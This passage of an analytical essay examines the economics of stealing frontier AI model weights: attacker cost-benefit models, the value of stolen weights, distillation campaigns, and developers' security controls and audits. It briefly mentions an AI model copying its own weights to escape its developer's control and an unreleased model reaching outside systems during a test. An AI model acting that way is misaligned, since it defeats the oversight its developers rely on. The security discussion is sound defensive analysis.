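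Frontier developers get almost none of this protection. Their value is concentrated and visible, so an attacker can list the best targets from memory. The attacker has to search only inside the company, to work out which of several thousand employees can reach the weights. An obscure firm with a mediocre model is much like Herley's careless internet users. Its security may be terrible, but hardly anyone will spend a month attacking it. It still has to worry about scalable attacks, which don't require choosing a target. As Schechter and Smith point out, an automated attack has to recognise what is worth stealing without human help, for instance by file type. Large model files would be fairly easy to recognise, although the attacker would then have to find a use for them.

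Herley's comparison depends on the price of an hour of human attention, which AI is lowering. If software could research a victim for ten cents (an invented figure), $2,800 would pay for 28,000 personalised attempts instead of 386. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to lower the threshold for attacks, especially in scouting victims and preparing tools, and thought it would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The blog post *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, describes a simple model by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which thousands of niche programs that nobody bothered to attack become worthwhile targets once finding and exploiting a flaw is cheap enough. Small AI firms should probably rely less on obscurity than Herley's figures suggest.

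### Protection that thieves cannot see

So far the attacker has known roughly how well each target is protected. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied what happens when thieves can't tell which targets are protected. They looked at Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police track it after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. They reasoned that fitting a Lojack does not make that car less likely to be stolen, so any fall in thefts across a city benefits everyone who parks there.

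*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports an estimate that three Lojack devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars that had the device, against roughly 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and the arrest rate was three times as high. The buyer or the buyer's insurer received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

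A rare device can have this effect because professional thieves steal many cars. If 2 per cent of cars carry one, stealing a single car carries a fairly low risk, but a workshop that breaks up 100 stolen cars a year has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one transmitter. In the formula, hidden protection lowers p and raises q a little for every target, because the thief has to treat each one as possibly protected.

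In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack only to certain models in certain states and advertised the fact, which allowed a useful comparison between protected and unprotected cars. The working paper *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) models the car thief's decision in almost the same form as G. The thief steals a car only if the payoff times the chance of delivering it, minus the cost of jail times the chance of failure, covers the cost of stealing it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 cars a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the system rose by about 22 a year, so nearly a fifth of the thefts avoided had moved to those states.

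AI developers have rough equivalents of both arrangements. Decoy files that raise an alarm when copied are a hidden protection, and if attackers suspect that every laboratory has them, laboratories without them benefit too. A much-publicised secure facility is closer to the Mexican Fords, and may send some attackers to a competitor. The comparison is limited because car thieves met Lojack by accident over hundreds of thefts, while a state planning one theft from one of a few laboratories will spend months trying to find out what is hidden there.

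### A state has already paid for its tools

The hypothetical state above spent $10 million on its attack, but it isn't obvious what that figure should include. A state that hacks regularly already has trained staff, a stock of software flaws, servers around the world and perhaps a foothold at a telecoms company. The full cost of an attack includes a share of the spending on all of these. The marginal cost includes only the extra spending the attack causes. A state deciding whether to attack should consider only the marginal cost, because it can't recover the rest by calling off the attack.

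If $9 million of the $10 million is a share of the cost of things the state already owns, the marginal cost is $1 million and the break-even chance of success falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An estimate of the cost of building the attack from nothing can make a developer feel much safer than it is. RAND's classes of operation partly allow for this by listing an operation's budget separately from the infrastructure it starts with.

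Criminals benefit in the same way on a smaller scale. Ransomware locks a victim's files until somebody pays. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) separates the fixed cost of running this software from the cost of handling each ransom. Once the software exists, each additional victim costs the gang very little.

The marginal cost of a serious operation is still well above zero. Staff sent after model weights could be working on something else, and the value of what they would have achieved is part of the cost. (An analyst should count it once, either in C or by comparing G with the best alternative.) A rare flaw also loses its value if a defender discovers it, as Schechter and Smith's model implies. The full cost matters earlier, when a government decides whether to build a hacking force at all, and no single laboratory's weights have to justify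 that expense.

There are no public figures for the marginal cost of a state operation, so the size of the discount is a guess. The discount is probably largest for routine intrusions with existing tools, and smallest for a top-priority operation that needs newly discovered flaws, new recruits and equipment built for one target.

### Attackers have to guess

Attackers act on estimates of p and V because they cannot observe either directly. The crew that needs a 5 per cent chance of success will pass up a laboratory where its real chance is 8 per cent if it thinks the chance is 3 per cent. It will also waste $50,000 on a hopeless target that it thinks is easy.

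Ransomware gangs have trouble judging value because, as Hernandez-Castro and colleagues point out, they don't know how much each victim would pay to recover the files. A gang that can't tell victims apart does best by asking everyone for the same amount. In a simple version of the researchers' model, where the number of payers falls in a straight line as the price rises, more than half the victims refuse to pay the most profitable price. Gangs can learn by trying different prices on thousands of people, but anyone stealing frontier weights will get far less practice.

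Attackers' errors in estimating a model's value may not cancel out, because those who most overrate the model are the most likely to try to steal it. A company that exaggerates its model's abilities to impress investors may therefore also attract thieves, and the theft can still harm the company even if the model is worth less than the thieves expected.

Attackers can reduce the risk of spending money on a failed attack by working in stages. Suppose a group can spend $5,000 looking for an opening, with a 10 per cent chance of finding one. If it finds one, spending another $45,000 gives it a 40 per cent chance of getting weights worth $1 million. Its overall chance of success is 4 per cent, below the 5 per cent needed to justify spending $50,000. But nine times out of ten it stops after spending $5,000, so its average cost is $9,500 and its expected gain after costs is $30,500. Cheap probing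 can therefore make sense even against a target that would not be worth attacking if the group had to pay for the whole attack in advance. Once an intruder has found a way in, the money already spent no longer matters, so it makes sense to stop only if the remaining steps look very unpromising.

### States are not trying to make a profit

All five models describe attackers who want money or can be treated as if they do, and none includes a test on intelligence agencies. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* deals with financially motivated attackers and leaves open which targets are most at risk from other attackers. In the abstract, Herley accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate "in high-assurance settings". Herley also notes that the profit constraint disappears if the gain is infinite or the attack costs nothing.

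V doesn't have to be money. It can stand for whatever a government would give up to have the weights, including the military or political advantage it expects from them, much as Becker counted an offender's pleasure as income. But this definition lets the formula fit any outcome, because an analyst can always say afterward that V must have been high if a state attacked and low if it didn't. To predict anything, the analyst has to estimate V beforehand from something else, such as what the government already spends on building its own models.

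The objection is correct that requiring G to be positive does little to restrain a rich state. If a government values frontier weights at $100 billion and an operation costs $10 million, a one-in-10,000 chance of success is enough to break even. Almost no realistic defence would push the odds below that, so a developer is unlikely to make theft unprofitable for such a state.

The comparison with other targets still applies, because even rich states run out of skilled people, especially for the most demanding operations. A hacking team working on one target is unavailable for others, even though the choice between them may not be very rational. An official might prefer a quick success to a valuable long shot, or a leader might demand a particular laboratory's model regardless of the odds.

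Suppose a state has one team free and values a laboratory's weights at $5 billion. An attempt to steal them would cost $10 million and have a 2 per cent chance of success, for an expected gain of $90 million. The same team could instead spend $10 million on a 30 per cent chance of stealing missile designs worth $200 million, for an expected gain of $50 million, so it goes after the weights. If the laboratory then halves the chance of success to 1 per cent, the expected gain from attacking it falls to $40 million. The attack would still be worthwhile, but the team goes after the missile designs because their expected gain is now higher.

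## What stolen weights are worth to different attackers

The value of stolen weights depends on what the attacker plans to do with them and on what it could do without them. If a free open-weight model would do the job nearly as well, the stolen weights are worth only the improvement they offer over that model.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists reasons an attacker might steal weights and argues that two obvious ones, selling public access to the model and selling the weights to another state, pay badly. The blog post is a set of quick notes and offers no data, but its main claims can be checked against other evidence.

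### Extortion and resale

Extortion is the easiest use for most criminals, because a gang that threatens to publish the weights needs no AI chips or machine learning skills. But the developer can't check whether the gang has deleted its copy. Suppose publication would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, and the developer thinks there is an even chance that the gang will publish or sell the weights after being paid. Paying saves $25 million on average, so the developer should pay no more than that. If its model is no better than the free ones, publication would cost it little, so it has little reason to pay.

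Banerjee suggests that another state might pay over $100 million for frontier weights, but gives three reasons to doubt it. Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, the buyer couldn't make money selling access, and the buyer would learn little from the weights alone about how the developer trained the model. These are good reasons for a company not to buy, but they matter less to a government that wants to run the best model in secret.

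Such a government might not need a seller, though. A price of $100 million is ten times the top budget for an OC4 operation in RAND's scheme, so a state with good hackers would probably try to steal the weights itself. The only governments left as buyers would be those with money and chips but weak hackers, and there can't be many of them.

### Running a rival service

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. A thief with a better, unreleased model would have something to sell that customers couldn't get elsewhere, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release the model too and undercut the thief.

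Prices in 2026 mostly support this. A thief would be competing with the hundreds of models that software developers can buy access to on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use in July, and most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI then launched Kimi K3 at prices well below those of the premium models it challenged.

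A shortage of computing power doesn't help the thief much either. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. That benefits anyone who owns chips, but they can run an open-weight model legally. Stolen weights would earn them only the extra that customers pay for a better model, and would expose them to lawsuits. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the passphrase into a suspicious service to check whether it is running a stolen copy.

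Banerjee's argument about public services is probably right for most of the world, but it is weaker for China. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models there, so it couldn't undercut a thief who did. A grey market of resellers gets around the restrictions, which shows that Chinese customers want American models despite having good free ones at home. A Chinese company serving a stolen model under its own brand might therefore make money, at least until somebody recognised the model.

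### Running the model without its safeguards

A criminal hacker may want a model that never refuses a request. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals from a stolen model, but it can also remove them from open-weight models, so the stolen weights are valuable to the hacker only to the extent that the stolen model has stronger dangerous abilities than open-weight models.

In hacking, that gap is several months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. GLM-5.3 could still turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

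Most criminals seem content with less than a stolen frontier model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers claimed to have their own model but which ran on jailbroken commercial models. If customers accept such a service, few will pay for a break-in at a frontier laboratory.

A lead of several months is worth more to attackers who are racing defenders to find software flaws, because a flaw loses much of its value once someone else finds it. This makes the newest weights attractive to serious hacking groups, and particularly to states. The harm they could do to the public with the model may far exceed what they would pay for it.

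### Saving the cost of training

Besides the cost of training, a thief saves months of research by an expert team, as Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

How much a thief saves by stealing weights depends on what it would otherwise have spent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor that learns what worked can skip much of that research and reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The amount a capable rival saves by stealing the weights is therefore closer to the cost of one training run than to everything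 the developer spent on research.

The saving from theft is also a one-off. Banerjee points out that the weights reveal little about the developer's methods beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. A company that steals one model may still be unable to train the next, and may have to steal again within the year.

### Military and intelligence use

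Governments already use commercial models for spying. Google's threat analysts found hackers working for North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using its Gemini models to research targets, write code and draft deceptive emails. UNC795, a group based in China, used Gemini several days a week. But Google could see these groups' requests, and it shut down accounts and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini's refusals.

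Running a copy of a model on its own computers keeps an agency's use private and lets it process secret documents that it can't easily send to a foreign company. An open-weight model offers the same privacy, so the value of stolen weights to an agency, as to criminals, is in how much more capable the stolen model is. An agency may care much more about that extra ability if a rival government has it too.

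The agency would need few chips to run the model. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 3-terabyte model takes at least 38 of them, and running it takes more because it also requires working memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI computing power equal to around 20 million H100s, so any government that can run a serious hacking operation can probably get a few dozen.

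### Speeding up the thief's own AI research

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be worth much more than a public one if it speeds up AI research. Banerjee's example is a future model that OpenAI uses internally to make research five times faster. A country that stole it would get the same speedup and could overtake its rivals.

This is the strongest case on the list, but the example leaves out computing. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research time waiting for chips, and the stolen model makes the other half five times faster. Research then takes 60 per cent as long, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. That would still be valuable to a country a few months behind, but only organisations already doing serious AI research could use it.

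For two more attackers on Banerjee's list, the value of stolen weights has little to do with market prices. Activists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open to everyone, and the model itself might copy its weights elsewhere to escape its developer's control.

### How the value falls as a model ages

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and laboratories don't always release their best models.

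Most other measurements of the gap are longer. In April, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, placed the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory makes an advance and narrowing as the others work out what it did. Stolen weights would be worth most just after such an advance.

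The value of stolen weights depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates, which put the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Suppose a model cost $400 million to train and a thief would pay that much to have it on release day. If an open-weight model catches up after six months, ending the thief's lead over free models, and each month of that lead is worth the same to the thief, then each month is worth about $67 million.

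| When the thief has the model running | Value with a 4-month lag | Value with a 6-month lag | Value with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | $700 million | $600 million | $550 million |
| On release day | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| 2 months after release | $200 million | $267 million | $300 million |
| 4 months after release | $0 | $133 million | $200 million |
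| 6 months after release | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| 8 months after release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If we ignore punishment, a $10 million operation against this model breaks even at a 2.5 per cent chance of success on release day. With a six-month lag, the break-even chance rises to 7.5 per cent four months after release, and after six months even certain success would not recover the cost.

The $400 million is the least certain number here. A company that could copy the developer's methods cheaply would pay less, and a government that wanted a military advantage might pay far more. The value is also unlikely to fall in a straight line or reach exactly zero, since the stolen model may remain better at some task. But the lag has a large effect whatever the starting price.

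RAND allows a year for an OC4 operation, which is longer than any of these lags. A state that starts planning when a model comes out may therefore get the weights too late for them to be worth much. It would do better to get into a laboratory's network, or recruit somebody there, and wait for the next model. This favours patient attackers and makes the developer's position matter more than any single model. A long operation is worthwhile against a laboratory that keeps producing the best models, but there is hardly any reason to attack one whose closed models are worse than the free ones.

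### Ord on computing at the time of use

Many recent models do better on hard problems if they spend more computing on inference, which means running the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this could make weights less worth stealing. Suppose training runs stop growing at about the size of GPT-4's, and developers improve their models by using 100 times as much computing for each task. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated falls to about a quarter of its previous level each year. The thief would still have to pay for all the inference, which would cost far more than the avoided training for anyone using the model as widely as its developer does.

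Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying training by 10 to the power of 0.7, or roughly five. By this rule, using 100 times as much inference is like using about 25 times as much training. A thief who can't afford the extra inference therefore gets something closer to a much smaller model.

Training costs have risen above GPT-4's level, contrary to Ord's assumption, so a thief in 2026 saves much more money than Ord imagined. Ord also considered that developers might use heavy inference during training, for example to generate better training data. In that case the developer has already paid for the inference, and a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit.

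Ord's argument about running costs still gives thieves a good reason not to steal weights for a mass-market service, but it gives a spy hardly any reason to hold back. Suppose a hard task takes 200,000 tokens of reasoning, which costs $1 at the half a cent per thousand tokens that RAND used in 2024. A public service handling 100 million such tasks a day would spend $400 million, the whole training cost in the earlier example, in four days. An intelligence agency with 1,000 tasks a day would spend $365,000 a year.

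### Do chip controls make theft more attractive?

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China might make stolen weights more valuable there, because having the weights removes the need for training, which is the part of the work that needs the most chips. A government that could spare 10,000 H100s, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about four years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's rough estimate for training Grok 4, a 2025 model. The same chips could run 250 copies of a stolen model that needs 40 chips per copy. Ord notes that inference can also be spread over many sites, whereas training benefits greatly from having all the chips in one data centre.

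Some Chinese AI developers are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A country short of chips can't make full use of a stolen model. Every chip that runs the model is unavailable for training, experiments or paying customers, and the problem is worst for models that need the most inference. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that distillation undermines chip controls but also needs advanced chips to work at scale. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which supports the controls, but the reasoning seems sound.

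Whether chip controls raise or lower the value of stolen weights probably depends on how widely the thief would use the model. The controls raise it for an agency that needs a few hundred copies and can't train anything as good, but lower it for a company that wants to serve millions of people.

### Distillation as the cheaper substitute

If a company would gain $200 million from stealing a model's weights and $120 million from distilling the model, theft makes sense only when its extra cost and risk amount to less than the $80 million difference.

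Distillation costs far less than a frontier training run. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had run distillation campaigns totaling over 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost about $480,000. Longer exchanges might raise this to several million dollars.

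| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Two other American developers made similar accusations that month. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and described extraction attempts by companies and researchers around the world. In a memo to a congressional committee, quoted in The News, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation and had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from.

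In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US government advisory, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The advisory said the Chinese government probably knew about this, and it called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

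That last claim goes beyond the public evidence. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. Parts of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with known dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025. China's embassy had dismissed similar White House claims in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. It still seems well established that large campaigns took place, because three competing developers reported them and Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers.

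Distillation has limits that theft doesn't. Toner told the Senate that distillation can't copy a whole model and works only as one part of a larger training process. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many answers the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has for training. A criminal gang or spy agency without its own AI laboratory can't do much with 16 million answers, though it can download an open-weight model that somebody else has distilled.

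### What distillation reveals about the demand for theft

The campaigns are good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models and will break contracts and use false accounts to get them. They also suggest these companies care about having the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits the idea that a model's value falls quickly with age.

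It is less clear whether the same companies would steal weights. Breaking a website's terms of use is a much smaller step than hacking a laboratory or bribing its staff, and carries far smaller penalties. A company may distill a model because that gives it most of what it wants, which leaves it little reason to steal the weights. Or it may distill because it badly wants the weights but has no way to get them. The traffic on Anthropic's servers would look the same in either case.

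The absence of known thefts is inconclusive because a competent weight thief tries to leave no trace, while distillation takes millions of requests that the developer can count on its own servers. Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracked during 2025, and argued that API access often makes a break-in unnecessary. But the distillation campaigns are better evidence about companies than about intelligence agencies, which may want to run a model privately and have less use for training data.

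Better defences against distillation could increase the demand for theft. The September advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. If this cuts the gain from distillation in the earlier example from $120 million to $40 million, the extra gain from stealing the weights rises from $80 million to $160 million. Some companies would give up or train on their own data instead, but one with a contact inside the laboratory would have more reason to use that contact to steal the weights.

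## How reachable and how well guarded the weights are

A company or state that wants a model's weights still has to reach the file, copy it and get the copy out. How hard that is depends on where the developer keeps the weights, how many people and programs can open them, and who could notice the theft.

### What makes weights easier to reach

To sell access to a model, a developer has to load the weights onto AI chips that take requests from the internet day and night, so it can't keep them only on a computer with no network connection, where they would be fairly safe. One set of chips can't handle all the requests for a popular model, so the developer runs many copies. At 40 chips per copy, a service with 100,000 chips would hold 2,500 copies.

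Many of these copies sit in other companies' buildings. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. It also supplied versions of Claude to national security customers on two classified Amazon clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a blog post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), argues that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply its computers. This is true for attacks that go through the supplier. But developers would not necessarily be safer on their own, because Amazon and Google have been guarding data centres for much longer than any AI start-up. Anthropic is now building its own data centres, and in October it added their physical security to its published goals.

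Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it is quickly adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's second risk report.

Anyone who can open the weights could steal them or have their account stolen by an attacker. If each such person has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of giving an attacker a way in, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent a year with 200 people and 2 per cent with 20. Contractors add to the numbers, though many can only send questions to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work, but they did not reach the weights.

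Researchers need more than that, because they retrain models, inspect their inner workings and test altered versions, and their tools may have to read the weights to do it. Anthropic's published history of its policy (2026) lists an October 2024 plan to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. Since then, AI agents have begun running experiments and editing code with permissions of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by April the company's use of agents had outgrown traditional methods of access control and monitoring. The company had concluded that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses".

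### Size as a protection

The size of a weight file used to look like a natural protection. A server running a model sends out mostly text, which takes up very little space, so a developer can limit outgoing traffic without customers noticing. Sending out a 3-terabyte file takes 28 days at 10 megabits per second, compared with less than three days at 100 megabits per second. Anthropic included such limits in the stronger security standard it activated in May 2025.

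The limit has to apply to each part of the network separately, because a large service sends out a lot of text in total. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 100 million answers a day would come to about 400 gigabytes.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compressing weights weakens the protection their size offers, so thefts that would once have taken months may be feasible in days. Developers therefore need tighter limits and quicker detection than the original file size suggests.

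### Who guards the weights

| Guardian | What it can do | Where it can do little |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security team | Restrict access, watch the logs, block transfers and dismiss staff | Punishing outsiders; stopping trusted insiders or attackers with unknown software flaws |
| Cloud provider | Protect the buildings and machines, spot intruders it has seen at other customers, and close accounts | Recognising a thief who uses a valid account; stopping its own senior staff |
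| Outside auditors | Find weaknesses before a thief does and report them | Stopping a theft in progress; finding what the company doesn't show them |
| Intelligence services | Warn of foreign operations, identify the attackers and sometimes disrupt them | Spotting a lone insider with no foreign contacts; protecting developers outside their own country and its allies |
| Police and courts | Arrest employees and criminals within reach, and punish companies that use stolen weights | Reaching spies who stay at home; getting every copy back |

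An employee has reason to fear every guardian in the table, while a foreign intelligence officer mostly has to worry about the security team and the cloud provider.

The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so each has some use for a customer's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at the companies that host its weights, and probably couldn't. The argument depends partly on whether a host's staff count as outsiders or insiders, because Anthropic's policy has excluded sophisticated insiders from that promise since May 2025. Either way, the developer relies heavily on the host's self-interest. A cloud company caught stealing from one customer would lose many others, which is probably a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit.

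Outside auditors often work from general standards. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, while ISO 27001 sets requirements for managing information security. Audits against these standards are good at catching carelessness, such as former employees' accounts that still work, but they don't test whether the company could withstand a year-long attack by a hundred professionals.

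Developers guard weights more effectively when they share what they know. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the US Congress in June that its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Meserole (2026) explained in *The AI Security Landscape* that many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, but that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, so they may be less prepared for methods that have already failed against one of the six.

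### What developers aim for and what they report

Anthropic publishes the most detail. In February it said its programme was meant to protect the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* added that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of software flaws.

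Until May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, objects that the wider exclusion probably covers many employees. Stein-Perlman also argues that a company that can't stop its insiders can't stop many outsiders either, because plenty of attackers can hack an insider.

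Anthropic's controls partly address this objection. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks even when the password is valid. An outsider with one stolen account would still need to get onto an approved network and obtain a second employee's approval. These measures are less of an obstacle to an insider who already works on the approved network and has a trusting colleague to approve the request.

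Other companies' aims are vaguer. In the summer of 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, xAI said that its security could stop a motivated non-state thief. It gave no evidence, and Stein-Perlman found the claim "very implausible". Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised the risks but did not say which attackers it could stop.

The controls that companies say are already in place should count for more than the companies' aims. Anthropic listed ten in February. Besides the limits on outgoing traffic and the second approver, they include hardware security keys, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and rules against storing weights outside the company's secure area. Since then, Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing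 clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But the August report blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify which six.

The ten don't include decoys, although Anthropic's 2024 plans mentioned fake model weights that would reveal an intruder. Anthropic may have dropped the idea, or it may be keeping quiet about where it uses decoys because they work by being hidden.

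OpenAI's public account is less detailed. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has a section on managing security risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's controls align with ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, and that OpenAI advises encrypting unreleased weights in transit. In August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI said it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These restrictions were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but they should also make theft harder.

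Some announced security work is still at an early stage. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow people down, but had put off the matching physical security. It said it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

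Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all published safety frameworks. Chinese and European developers are harder to judge. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies, none of them from mainland China or the European Union. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers have less to guard after release, but they must still protect their unreleased models. Mistral, the leading French developer, keeps some of its weights private.

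### Outside checks

Outside checks on weight security are much rarer than promises about it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, which does not cover weight security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, may request one. The Trust did not request one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document. In October, Anthropic said it had committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its internal information. If their work extends to weight security, they could examine what the public versions of the risk reports leave out.

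The problem is partly unavoidable, because publishing a full list of weaknesses would help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting parts of its security roadmap, but it lets all full-time employees read the complete version. A spy on the staff could therefore read it, while outside researchers and most customers can't.

Reviewers without special access mostly assess companies' documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, reports that the five American frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per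 cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores cover all kinds of AI risk, and Stelling and colleagues note that written commitments may not match what a company does. A company with excellent security and a badly written framework would score poorly. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how easily any company's weights could be stolen.

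### Are the leading companies at SL3?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but cites no audit. It notes that Anthropic's ban on unapproved software is an SL4 measure in RAND's scheme, and that its traffic limits come close to another, though Anthropic enforces them through the network instead of the hardware. Other outsiders guess lower. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most laboratories at SL2 or SL3, and Stein-Perlman put OpenAI slightly above SL2 in 2025.

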